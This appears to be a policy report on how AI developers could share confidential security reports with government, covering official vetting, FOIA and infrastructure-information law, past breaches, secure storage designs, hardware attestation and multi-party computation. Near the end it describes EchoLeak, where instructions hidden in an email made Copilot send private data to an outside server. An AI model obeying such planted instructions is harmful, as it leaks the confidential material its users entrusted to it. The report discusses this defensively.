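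Clearing people needn't delay the work. A recipient in the Defense Department could start with existing staff, because an employee who already has a clearance can move to another part of the department in about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. About 80% of the people agencies vet can begin work after a preliminary check, before their full investigations end. That is sensible for most jobs, but officials should not read security reports until their own investigations are complete.

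A clearance mainly tests whether someone will keep the government's secrets. It doesn't establish that they have no stake in a competitor. US law already bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own or their spouses' financial interests. For officials who read the companies' reports, the government could add a simpler rule that they, their spouses and their dependent children hold no shares or options in any AI developer. Officials who used to work for one of the companies could also avoid reading its reports, or its rivals', for two years.

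The rules on later employment have a larger gap. Former officials cannot represent a new employer before the government on specific matters they handled, and senior officials face further limits on contacting their old agencies. These rules restrict lobbying, but they do not generally stop an official who has read Larkfield's return from joining a rival's security team the following month. The official would remember Larkfield's weaknesses even if they never handed over a document.

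A long ban on working for AI companies would make it harder to hire and keep people who understand model security, because they often come from those companies and may want to return. CAISI already has trouble keeping leaders. A one-year ban on security and strategy jobs at other AI developers would be easier to accept, and by the time it ended, many of the flaws and access figures in a quarterly return would have changed. Officials would have to agree to the ban before they read any of the information, and the government might have to pay them for part of the year.

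The same rules should cover outside experts, contractors and staff on loan from companies, who may return to industry jobs sooner than permanent officials would. Larkfield could see the names of the people who will read its information and object to anyone with a conflict of interest that the agency had missed. The agency should make the final decision, since a company with a veto could exclude its best-informed critics.

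Each extra reader, in government or at the company, adds some risk that vetting cannot remove. Five well-chosen officials would probably be safer than fifty with the same clearances. Even five trustworthy officials could not keep the return secret if a court or a public records law required their agency to release it.

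## Protecting shared information in law

Once a company gives the government a security report, other people can try to get it. A journalist can file a records request, a customer who is suing the company can send a subpoena, and a regulator can ask a colleague for a copy. Several federal laws block some of these requests. Congress wrote all of these laws for other purposes, so a company has to check whether its report meets their conditions.

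| What a company fears | Rules that help | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Release to the public | Exemptions 3 and 4 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) | Anything the company has already made public |
| Penalties from regulators | Regulatory-use bars in the 2015 Sharing Act and a 2022 law on cyber incidents | Probably most figures about staff and vetting |
| Discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit hands over relevant documents | The 2022 law and the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) programme | Records the company keeps for its own use |
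| Loss of legal privilege | Clauses in the same three laws | Reports sent under an ordinary agreement |
| Antitrust claims | An exemption in the 2015 Sharing Act | Deals between rivals on other subjects |
| Leaks to rivals | The Trade Secrets Act and PCII's criminal penalties | Harm already done |

Legal privilege lets a company withhold its lawyers' confidential advice, and some documents prepared for lawsuits, from an opponent. Most federal appeals courts hold that a company that shows a privileged document to the government loses the privilege against everyone else too. The court that covers California took this view in 2012, so AI companies based there face this problem.

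### The general rules

FOIA lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Classified records have their own exemption. Most security reports would depend on exemption 3 or 4 for protection.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires agencies to withhold. It is the more reliable of the two, because the agency only has to show that the other statute applies.

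Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it gets from outside the government. For decades, courts applied it only if release would cause "substantial competitive harm", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Invalidates the Requirement to Show Substantial Competitive Harm* (2019). The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received through food stamps. The Court let the department withhold the figures because shops don't usually publish them and the government had long promised to keep them private, as Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) explains.

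Information now counts as confidential "at least" when its owner actually treats it as private and the government has given an assurance of privacy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019). That wording leaves open whether the assurance is required, so a careful company would get one in writing before sending anything.

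Larkfield's quarterly return should pass this test, since companies don't normally publish how often testers steal their products. But if Larkfield had said in a blog post that only nine people could read its weights, an agency could not call that figure confidential. Under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, an agency can withhold information only if it also reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. The agency could easily show this for information that reveals a route to the weights, but would find it harder for the share of training changes that an expert reviewed.

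Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information, and the Trade Secrets Act obliges it to. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets or similar business information without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. The federal appeals court in Washington has held that the Act covers at least everything that exemption 4 does. A company cannot sue under the Act, but since *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) it has been able to ask a court to stop a planned release. Agencies must normally warn the company before releasing its information. The Act does less to prevent sharing within the government, because officials can often find legal authority to give a report to another agency.

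A company can add protection with a nondisclosure agreement, which could name who may read its security reports, forbid certain uses and require officials to delete the reports after a year. The agreement could not override FOIA or a court order, but it would provide the assurance of privacy that helped the shops in *Argus Leader*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* advises companies to check their other contracts as well. Larkfield's cloud provider, for example, may have forbidden it to share details of the data centre.

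Federal laboratories, including NIST, can sign a stronger kind of contract called a cooperative research and development agreement. By statute, the government may not disclose confidential business information that a company provides under such an agreement, and it can protect the results of joint work for up to five years. This would be better suited to a joint study of how to guard model weights than to a routine quarterly report.

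### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

Congress created the PCII programme in 2002, when officials wanted power companies, banks and others to tell them about weaknesses that terrorists might exploit. The White House had proposed exempting information about such weaknesses from FOIA. A House committee extended the exemption to a much broader category of information and added some of the other protections industry wanted, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

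The U.S. Code sets strict conditions for protection under the 2002 Act. A company must voluntarily send the information to the Department of Homeland Security, the only agency the law covers. Information that the department has compelled doesn't qualify, nor does anything the company submits to get a licence or during regulatory proceedings. The information must concern the security of critical infrastructure and not be customarily public. The company must also mark it with a statement that it expects protection under the Act.

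A company that meets these conditions gets a lot in return:

- No federal or state agency can release the information under a public records law.
- Nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent, if the company submitted it in good faith.
- The company keeps any legal privilege.
- Officials can use it only for the programme's purposes, with exceptions for criminal investigations, Congress and GAO.
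- An official who knowingly leaks it faces up to a year in prison and must lose their job.

The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) programme protects a company's submission but not the facts in it, so a regulator who learns of a weakness described there from an inspection or a former employee can still act on it. Sending information to the programme also doesn't satisfy a company's legal duty to report it.

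### The 2015 Sharing Act and its expiry dates

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Agencies must withhold both from the public, and a company that shares them doesn't lose privilege or trade secret protection. Rival companies can exchange them without breaking antitrust law. Federal agencies may use them only for listed purposes, such as finding security flaws, responding to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting spies. Before sharing, companies must remove personal details unrelated to a threat.

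Two features of the Act make it awkward for security reports. A company is generally protected from lawsuits over sharing information with the government only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's system, and the U.S. Code forbids the president to set up a second system at the Defense Department or the NSA. The government must also pass what it receives to seven departments and offices as quickly as it practicably can, including the Commerce Department, which imposes export controls. The Act is designed to spread information widely, which would not suit a company that wanted only five officials to read its report.

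In early December 2026 the Act was in force, but due to expire on 11 December. It has already lapsed more than once:

- Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not renew it in time.
- Congress restored it on 12 November 2025, until 30 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*
- It lapsed again at the end of January and returned in early February, as CNAS (2026) recounts. That extension ran to 30 September.
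- A stopgap funding bill then moved the date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

*Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the House introduced a bill on 8 December that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and give the Act another short extension.

Most of Congress appears to want a longer renewal. The obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants the law to limit the government's contacts with social media companies. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension but the Senate version doesn't. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027,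 which may end the stalemate.

Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset* explains that companies can still share information lawfully during a lapse in the Act, but can't rely on its protections. Information shared before the lapse stays protected. A company that reports every three months would therefore have to check each time whether the law still applied.

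### The incident-reporting law of 2022

Once a final rule takes effect, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require many infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House was still reviewing it on 10 November. The final text isn't public, so AI companies can't yet tell whether it covers them. Until the rule takes effect, companies can report incidents voluntarily and ask for PCII protection.

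The 2022 law is the only one of the three that deals thoroughly with lawsuits. It bars anyone from obtaining a report through discovery or using it as evidence in any court. The same protection covers drafts, emails and other records that a company created solely to prepare the report. But an engineer's notes on how hackers got in, written so that colleagues could repair the system, would still be open to discovery.

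### Do these laws fit a company's own defences?

The 2015 and 2022 laws were written mainly to deal with attacks, but a security report mostly describes the company. The definitions in the U.S. Code (2024) apply differently to different parts of Larkfield's report.

| Part of the report | 2015 Sharing Act | PCII, if Larkfield counts as infrastructure | 2022 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route testers took to the weights | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
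| Products with unfixed flaws | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Staff without completed background checks | Arguable | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Number of people who can read the weights | Doubtful | Probably covered | Not covered |
| A confirmed intrusion | Mostly covered | Covered | Covered, if the rule applies to Larkfield |

The 2015 Sharing Act defines threat indicators broadly. They can include a method of defeating a security control, even if no attacker has used it. They can also include a security vulnerability, which the law defines as any attribute of "hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a control. Larkfield could argue that letting two people access the weights before their background checks are complete is a flaw in a procedure.

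The argument is weaker for good results. An indicator must be "necessary to describe or identify" a threat or weakness, and a report that all nine employees passed their checks identifies no weakness. Larkfield would also struggle to call background checks a defensive measure, because the definition covers measures applied to an information system, and a background check is applied to a person. On this reading, the law would protect Larkfield's figures more when they reveal a weakness than when they don't.

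The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the existing definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI". But he told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that Congress should still update them to include distillation attacks, among other things.

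PCII fits the content of a security report much better. Its definition covers assessments of how well a system can resist attack, explicitly including security testing and risk audits. But it is unclear whether an AI company counts as critical infrastructure, which federal law defines as systems so vital that their incapacity or destruction would be debilitating for security, the economy or public health. A thief could copy Larkfield's weights without disabling its servers. Larkfield could argue that it qualifies because hospitals and power companies rely on its products, or because information technology is already a critical infrastructure sector. Its case would be weakest for an internal model with no customers. Formally designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in August, would remove most of this uncertainty.

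The 2022 law doesn't cover test results. Under that law, an incident must put a system at risk "without lawful authority", and Larkfield had authorised its testers.

### Laws written for defences

In three other industries, officials have protected this kind of information for years.

Nuclear plants must describe their guards, alarms and security plans to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A 1980 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act created a category called Safeguards Information for these details. The information is unclassified, but people can read it only if they need it, pass a criminal record check and are judged trustworthy. The rules bind the plant and its contractors as well as the government, so an engineer who handles the information carelessly breaks the law. A similar category for AI security would give a company a legal reason to restrict its own test reports, though the company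 would also have to run more background checks.

Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information worked similarly for high-risk chemical plants. It covered their vulnerability assessments and security plans, which only people with training and a reason to see them could read. The information was exempt from FOIA and state records laws. In July 2023 Congress let the chemical security programme's legal authority lapse, so the department could no longer require plans or inspect sites, but it still held the plans it had collected. An AI company should therefore ask what would happen to its reports if the programme that collected them ended.

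Bank supervision is the best model for preventing the loss of privilege. Under a 2006 law, a bank that gives a privileged document to its examiner keeps the privilege against everyone else. The bank can therefore show examiners a lawyer's frank account of what went wrong without making it available to its opponents in court. FOIA has a separate exemption for examination reports, and a bank generally can't publish its own report without the regulator's permission.

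None of these industries has a general regulatory-use bar. Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners can penalise a company for what they read. They still get the information because the company can't operate without their approval and because they can inspect the plant or bank themselves. Congress could adopt the same confidentiality rules for AI without giving officials those powers, but officials would then have to rely much more on companies' honesty.

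### California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 exempts summaries of risk from internal model use, incident reports, and reports from employees from the state's public records law. Before the state shares an incident report, it must strongly consider the risk to the company's trade secrets and cybersecurity. But SB 53 has no clause to preserve privilege and doesn't stop the attorney general from using a summary to show that a company broke its own framework.

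New York's general records law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets whose release would injure a company's competitive position. It also protects information whose release would endanger the computer security of the company that shared it, which covers much of what a security report contains. As in California, this confidentiality doesn't stop the state from fining the company.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act goes further than SB 53 in some ways. Everyone who helps apply the Act must protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it properly, and must delete it when they no longer need it. SB 53 doesn't require deletion. But Article 78 also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality agreement. The duty of confidence also doesn't keep the information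 from the company's own regulator, since the Commission collects it to enforce the Act.

In the United Kingdom, the legal protection of shared information depends on which body receives it. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department that the Act does cover, so the department would need to rely on the exemptions for confidential and commercially sensitive information to withhold what a company had shared.

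### The regulatory-use bar

The argument for a regulatory-use bar is that companies would be more candid if they didn't fear a penalty. The government probably wouldn't have discovered the weaknesses they disclose on its own, so it would lose little by promising not to punish companies for them.

Aviation provides some evidence that legal protection encourages candour. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator agrees not to use the reports to punish them. NASA has received more than two million reports. The regulator's promise does not cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot who broke a rule deliberately can still be penalised. However, pilots have their own lives at stake and often gain nothing by staying silent, so a company hiding a weakness from its investors may not be as candid.

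Evidence from cybersecurity is weaker. In early November 2026, 35 business groups told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the 2015 Sharing Act's "legal certainty". Yet after a year of lapses and short extensions, Daniel told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, although the uncertainty may have put off new participants. Companies that already shared information may have expected Congress to restore the law. They were also mostly sharing facts about hackers, which are much less embarrassing than facts about themselves.

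The main objection to barring regulators from using shared information is that it can shield negligence. If Larkfield kept reporting the same weakness without fixing it, the company could argue that officials were forbidden to act on what they knew. It might also report a weakness early so that regulators could not use the information later.

The existing bars are narrower than this objection implies. The 2015 Sharing Act stops governments only from using the information to regulate lawful activities or steps taken to follow mandatory standards, so a company that had broken the law might not be protected. The 2022 law covers only information that an agency obtained "solely" through a report to CISA. Its bar doesn't apply to a regulator that lets companies meet its reporting rules by reporting to CISA. Both laws let officials use what they learn to write new cybersecurity rules. If every AI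 company reported that its contractors were poorly vetted, a regulator with the right powers could require better vetting from all of them.

Neither law clearly settles whether a regulator may use a report to decide where to look. An inspector who had heard about Larkfield's failed test could visit the next week, find the same weakness and claim to have discovered it independently. A strict ban on using reports this way would forbid that, but it would also make inspections harder, because the inspector would have to prove that the visit had nothing to do with the report.

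A bar would deal with much of the negligence problem if it expired at an agreed repair deadline and never covered false reports. But officials would need enough technical skill to set a realistic deadline.

### One test report, four routes

Larkfield's testers wrote ten pages on how they copied the weights out of storage. Its lawyers had commissioned the report to advise on the company's legal duties, so suppose that it is privileged. Larkfield could send it to the government in four ways:

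1. to CAISI, under a nondisclosure agreement
2. to the Department of Homeland Security as PCII, if the department agrees that Larkfield is critical infrastructure
3. to the same department's system for the 2015 Sharing Act, while the Act is in force
4. to California, attached to the quarterly summary of internal-use risk

| Who wants the report | CAISI | PCII | 2015 Sharing Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
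| A journalist | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Commerce's export officials | Yes, unless the agreement forbids it | Only to help protect infrastructure | Yes, for the listed purposes | Only if California shares it |
| A regulator that wants to fine Larkfield | Yes, unless the agreement forbids it | No | No, if Larkfield acted lawfully | Yes |
| A customer suing Larkfield | Probably | No | No | Probably |

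A journalist's request would fail by every route, but for different reasons. CAISI would have to defend its use of exemption 4 if the journalist sued. The Department of Homeland Security could rely on a statute that requires it to withhold the material. Under the 2015 Sharing Act, that requirement covers only pages that describe weaknesses or defences, so a page on the testers' fees would need exemption 4. California's exemption refers to the summary, so Larkfield would have to argue that the attachment was part of it.

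Whether the customer can get the report from Larkfield depends on privilege. Larkfield would probably lose the privilege by giving the report to CAISI or California, and the customer could then demand Larkfield's own copy. Sharing the report under either of the two federal statutes would preserve the privilege. But if engineers had commissioned the report for ordinary maintenance, it would never have been privileged, and the customer could obtain Larkfield's copy however the company had shared it. A congressional committee could also subpoena Larkfield directly.

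PCII is the safest of the four routes if Larkfield qualifies, but a company that reports directly to CAISI or the NSA gets no PCII protection. Congress could change this with a small amendment, because the statute defines only one department as a covered agency. The amendment could add whichever office Congress chooses to receive security reports, and specify that AI developers count as critical infrastructure for this purpose.

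## Moving and storing the information safely

Laws can punish an official who leaks a security report, but they won't stop a foreign hacker from stealing it. A government store of information about five AI companies' security weaknesses would be an attractive target, because a hacker could use it to choose which company to attack and how. The agency that runs the store should therefore expect attacks from skilled state hackers. Hackers have already broken into a similar store at CISA.

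### The break-in at CISA

Companies that held dangerous chemicals reported to CISA through an online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT). According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the system stored details of each site's chemicals, assessments of the site's vulnerabilities, and security plans that described fences, alarms and cyber defences. It also stored personal details of people who wanted access to restricted areas, so that the government could check them for links to terrorism.

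In January 2024, hackers got into the system through Ivanti Connect Secure, a product that lets people log in to a network remotely. CISA already knew the product had serious flaws.

- **11 January:** CISA applied the fixes that Ivanti recommended, and ran Ivanti's tool for detecting break-ins every day, according to CyberScoop's *Ivanti-linked breach of CISA potentially affected more than 100,000 individuals*.
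- **19 January:** CISA ordered other federal agencies to deal with the flaws.
- **23 January:** The intrusion began. The hackers got past both the fixes and the detection tool. They installed a web shell, a hidden program for running commands on the device, and used it several times over two days.
- **26 January:** CISA took the system offline after one of its vendors warned it of a possible break-in.
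- **29 March:** The Department of Homeland Security notified Congress of a major incident.
- **20 June:** CISA sent formal letters to the companies, almost five months after it discovered the intrusion.

In its letter to companies, CISA (2024) said its investigation had found no evidence that the hackers took data or got beyond the Ivanti device. CISA had also encrypted everything in the system. But in a notice to Congress, which Grassley (2025) attached to a letter demanding more answers, the department reported that the system was so old, and recorded so little, that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". The system held records on 506,191 people, and copies of the encryption keys were in the same environment, although CISA said the hackers could not have seen them. CISA did not identify the hackers, but their methods matched those of state-sponsored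 groups.

CISA offered 18 months of identity protection to people it had vetted since December 2015. It had no contact details for them, so it asked the companies to warn them. It kept the system offline. In March 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley was still asking whether the hackers had stolen anything.

Much of this information should no longer have been there. The letter covered submissions going back to June 2007. The chemical security programme's legal authority had expired on 28 July 2023, as CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* notes, almost six months before the break-in. The security plans were still useful to a thief. CISA might have kept the plans in the hope that Congress would renew the programme, but it could have moved them offline while it waited.

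The 2015 theft of US security clearance files shows how long a government can take to work out what it has lost. That September, OPM (2015) raised its estimate of how many people had their fingerprints stolen, from 1.1 million to 5.6 million. A company can fix a flaw after a leak, but its employees can't change their fingerprints, which is a good reason to keep personal details out of security reports unless an official needs them.

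### Five ways to share a report

The table lists five designs in order of how much information leaves the company.

| Design | What is exposed | What officials can do | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the company | Officials' notes and memories | Read documents and question staff | Travel and staff time | Officials miss a pattern across companies |
| Company-run reading room | Notes, and anything a reader photographs | Search files and return to them later | Secure computers and staff at each company | The company learns what officials suspect |
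| Encrypted portal | Copies of the files a company uploads | Study files at length and compare companies | One shared system | A single flaw exposes many companies |
| Government enclave | Copies, combined with classified intelligence | Match weaknesses to hackers' plans | Accredited rooms and cleared staff | An insider copies files |
| Automated feed | A constant stream of data | Notice changes as they happen | Sensors, software and analysts | Hackers exploit the connection |

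Since hackers broke into the email system of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, banks have pressed for the two designs that keep documents in the company. The hackers had access to more than 100 accounts and about 150,000 emails from May 2023 until February 2025, Banking Dive reported, citing Bloomberg. In its first public notice, the OCC said there was no sign of any effect on the financial sector. Six weeks later, it disclosed that the emails contained "highly sensitive information" about banks' finances (OCC, 2025).

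The OCC's staff had accumulated banks' secrets in an ordinary email system. Any of the five designs could fail in the same way if an official read a report securely and then emailed a summary to a colleague.

The breach also led JPMorgan Chase and BNY to stop sharing information with the OCC electronically, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Citi continued to share electronically because it had not been sending classified information by email, a source told Banking Dive. Banks must eventually answer their supervisor, but an AI company in a voluntary programme could stop reporting permanently.

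In June 2025, SIFMA and three other financial trade groups asked the Treasury to let banks keep sensitive documents on their own systems (SIFMA, 2025). Officials would read them on site, or on bank computers that limited downloading, copying and printing. The groups also wanted regulators to delete the most sensitive material they already held, including the results of penetration tests. Banks have other reasons to want this, since regulators with fewer records may find less to criticise. But the security argument applies at least as strongly to AI companies, whose test results could help someone steal a model.

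**Visits** would be practical because there are few leading AI companies. Five companies reporting every quarter would need only 20 visits a year. But an official might read Larkfield's test report in March and a rival's in April without noticing that both sets of testers had exploited the same product. Detailed notes would help, but they would also create a small government store of sensitive information.

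**A reading room** can be a physical room or a locked-down computer that officials use remotely. Officials can search several years of one company's records there, which makes comparison over time easier. But the company can see which files they open, which is a problem if officials suspect the person who runs the room. Officials could hide what interests them by also requesting files they don't need, but that would take longer.

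**Encrypted portals** already exist in the electricity industry. NERC, the industry's standards body, runs a Secure Evidence Locker for documents that power companies submit to its auditors. According to ReliabilityFirst (2023), one of the regional bodies that carry out the audits, the locker encrypts files as soon as they arrive and keeps each company's files separate. Analysts study them in temporary, isolated environments. Nobody extracts the files or backs them up, and the locker has no connection to other systems. If the locker failed, a company could upload its originals again.

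NERC got approval in 2020 to spend up to $3.8 million developing the locker, according to Balch & Bingham's *FERC Approves Financing for ERO SEL* (2020). Split among five AI companies, that would be up to $760,000 each, though a system meant to stop top state hackers would probably cost more. The published descriptions come from organisations that use the locker, and they cover how it should work but not how well it has resisted attack.

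Electricity companies can share different kinds of evidence in different ways. For evidence about the physical protection of important sites, NPCC (2023), another regional body, let companies show auditors the files on a company system, give them remote access, or upload the files to the locker. Companies can also build their own lockers, but Texas RE says these need certification and approval.

**A government enclave** is an isolated government system in which analysts combine companies' reports with classified intelligence. An NSA analyst could check Larkfield's list of unfixed products against the flaws that foreign hackers were exploiting that week. The other designs make this harder because classified intelligence can't go onto an ordinary company computer. Outsiders struggle to reach an isolated system, so insiders account for more of the risk, as the NSA found in 2013 when contractor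 Edward Snowden copied its files.

**Automated feeds** would work like CRISP's sensors on electricity companies' networks. They would need a permanent connection, possibly to the systems that hold the weights. One-way hardware can stop hackers from coming in through that connection, but it would still let a thief send weights out. The connection should therefore be extremely slow. At 1,000 bits per second, a feed could easily report how many people opened the weights each day, but sending out one terabyte of stolen weights would take about 250 years.

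Different parts of a report suit different designs. Larkfield could send its one-page quarterly return through a portal, because officials need to compare those figures across companies. Its ten-page account of how testers copied the weights could stay in a reading room. If intelligence officers learned that hackers were exploiting a particular product, Larkfield could tell the enclave whether it used that product without sending the rest of its product list.

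### One store or five

Suppose five companies report to the government, and each store of reports has a 2% chance of a breach each year. Assume that breaches are independent and that a thief who gets into a store takes everything in it.

| | One shared store | Five separate stores |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one company's report | 2% | 9.6% |
| Chance of losing two or more | 2% | 0.4% |
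| Chance of losing all five | 2% | About 1 in 310 million |
| Average number of reports lost per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With separate stores, the chance that all five stay safe is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of losing at least one. The chance of losing all five is 0.02⁵. Separation makes small losses more common and a total loss extremely unlikely, but the average number of reports stolen stays the same.

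Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on what the thief wants. For a foreign government that needed only one good model, one company's report might be enough, and separate stores would give it more chances to steal one. But a thief with all five reports could pick the weakest company, find flaws that several companies shared, and try another company if the first attempt failed. Losing all five reports could therefore do more than five times as much damage as losing one.

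The calculation also leaves out the companies' own copies. Larkfield has to keep its test report whatever the government does, so a reading room at Larkfield doesn't have to create a new store. If each company's own store also had a 2% risk, adding a shared government store would raise the chance of at least one loss only slightly, from 9.6% to 11.4%. But the shared store would account for almost all of the risk of losing everything at once.

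Breaches of different systems are unlikely to be fully independent, because the systems may share a weak product. In a single week in January 2024, hackers used flaws in Ivanti's products to get into both CSAT and CISA Gateway, a separate portal for tools that help protect infrastructure. A CISA official told CyberScoop that the Gateway breach was "quite limited".

If a quarter of each store's 2% risk comes from a flaw that would open all five, the chance of a total loss rises from 1 in 310 million to 1 in 200. That is still a quarter of the risk of the shared store, but only because the other three-quarters of each store's risk remains independent. Separate stores should therefore use different log-in products, administrators and encryption keys, since five folders on one server would provide little of the benefit.

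### Rules for handling the files

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out controls for the related problem of letting outside experts test an AI company's models without putting the models at risk. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the paper with support from Google. The paper draws on discussions with 39 experts and does not cover access by government regulators, but some of the material is similar. For outside evaluators who hold test results, Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure as a high risk and every other danger as medium or low. They also warn that stolen log-ins, and access that continues after the work has ended, make other threats worse. They describe the ratings, which are expert judgements, as indicative.

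Several of their controls would suit security reports, along with rules from banking and electricity.

Each company's files should be stored separately under their own encryption key, and no everyday account should be able to open all of them. An analyst who needed to compare companies could do so in a temporary environment like the electricity locker's, and keep only the result.

**Named readers.** The agency should approve individuals, not whole offices. This matters because officials from across the administration take part in the White House's framework for reviewing models, according to Axios. Each reader would log in with a physical security key, and their access would expire automatically unless a manager renewed it. Agencies can easily neglect such rules. SIFMA cites a 2025 inspector general's report, which found that two years after a breach, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's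 guidance did not properly limit who could see confidential information about companies.

The company could inspect a log of who opened each file, when, and what they did with it. Larkfield might notice that an official who had left the programme was still opening its reports, which the agency could easily miss among five companies' records. The agency should keep the logs on a separate system so that a hacker could not erase them. After a break-in, good logs would also help establish what the hackers had seen, which CISA could not do with its old system.

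NERC deletes evidence about a possible breach of the rules from the electricity locker after two years, according to NAES, a company that provides services to power plants. An AI agency could keep access figures for two years to see trends, but delete the details of a successful test as soon as Larkfield had fixed the problem and someone had checked the repair. It should also delete everything, or move it offline, if the programme loses its legal authority.

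Officials will sometimes need to discuss a file by email. NERC's guidance suggests that auditors refer to, for example, "line 222" of a company's firewall settings and ask why it allows such broad access, without copying the network addresses into the message. Anyone who intercepted the email would learn that a problem existed but not which addresses it affected.

**Breach notice.** SIFMA and the other groups want agencies to notify affected companies within 72 hours. US banks must report serious computer incidents to their regulators within 36 hours, but agencies only have to notify companies "as expeditiously as practicable". CISA told CyberScoop that it waited to announce its breach partly because it was looking for evidence of theft. An AI company would need to hear sooner, even if the agency was still unsure whether anything had been stolen. Larkfield could fix the flaws described in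 its report and suspend contractors' access within days, but only if it knew that someone might have read the report.

A breach notice should also trigger an automatic pause in company uploads. During the OCC breach, some bank examiners still expected files through the usual channels while their headquarters was investigating.

**Limits on AI tools.** Officials may want an AI model to summarise long reports or look for patterns, but the model could leak what it reads. Hurel and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An attacker's instructions, hidden in an email, could make Copilot send private data to an outside server when it processed the email. A malicious insider at an AI company could plant similar instructions in a document meant for the government.

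An AI tool should therefore run inside the isolated environment, with no internet access and only one company's files at a time. It should keep no data after the work is done, and its developer should not receive the files or train on them. Choosing a model is difficult because the best ones come from the companies the government is monitoring. Officials could use a rival's model to read about Larkfield's weaknesses if it ran entirely on government machines, but they would still have to trust that the rival had not tampered with it. An open model would avoid giving business to one of Larkfield's competitors, but it could also have hidden faults.

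### Proving what a machine runs

A company that sends files to a government computer has to trust the software there, but hardware attestation lets the company check some of what it is trusting.

1. As the computer starts, a secure part of its chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key linked to its manufacturer.
3. Larkfield's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version it has already inspected.
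4. If they match, Larkfield sends the key that decrypts its report. If someone has altered the software, the fingerprint changes and Larkfield sends nothing.

Larkfield could use this to confirm that a government system was running software with no export button. Officials could use it to confirm that Larkfield's automated feed came from the counting program they had approved.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell chips that support hardware attestation, and large cloud companies rent out machines that use them. For evaluators who need access to model weights, Hurel and colleagues recommend trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that usually rely on attestation.

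Attestation is not yet reliable enough to be the only defence against a state. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems. With those keys, they could make a machine appear to run approved software when it didn't. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so attestation gives the least protection against whoever owns the building where the machine is kept.

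Attestation also cannot show that the approved software is safe. The Ivanti product at CISA had flaws when its maker shipped it, so a matching fingerprint would not have kept the hackers out. Attestation also cannot show that the figures someone types into a form are true.

### Totals without individual figures

Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to anyone. Suppose Larkfield and two rivals want to tell the government how many people in total can read their weights. Each company splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to it, then gives one part to each of three computers run by different organisations.

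| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | 52 | −61 | 23 | 14 |
| Company B | −30 | 75 | −36 | 9 |
| Company C | 41 | −8 | −13 | 20 |
| Sum | 63 | 6 | −26 | 43 |

Each computer adds up its own column and sends the sum to the government, which adds the three sums and gets 43. No single computer holds enough information to reveal that Larkfield's number is 14. A real system would draw the parts from a much larger range, so that their size revealed nothing about the original numbers. But if all three organisations running the computers cooperated, they could reconstruct every number, so the companies would have to choose organisations unlikely to conspire.

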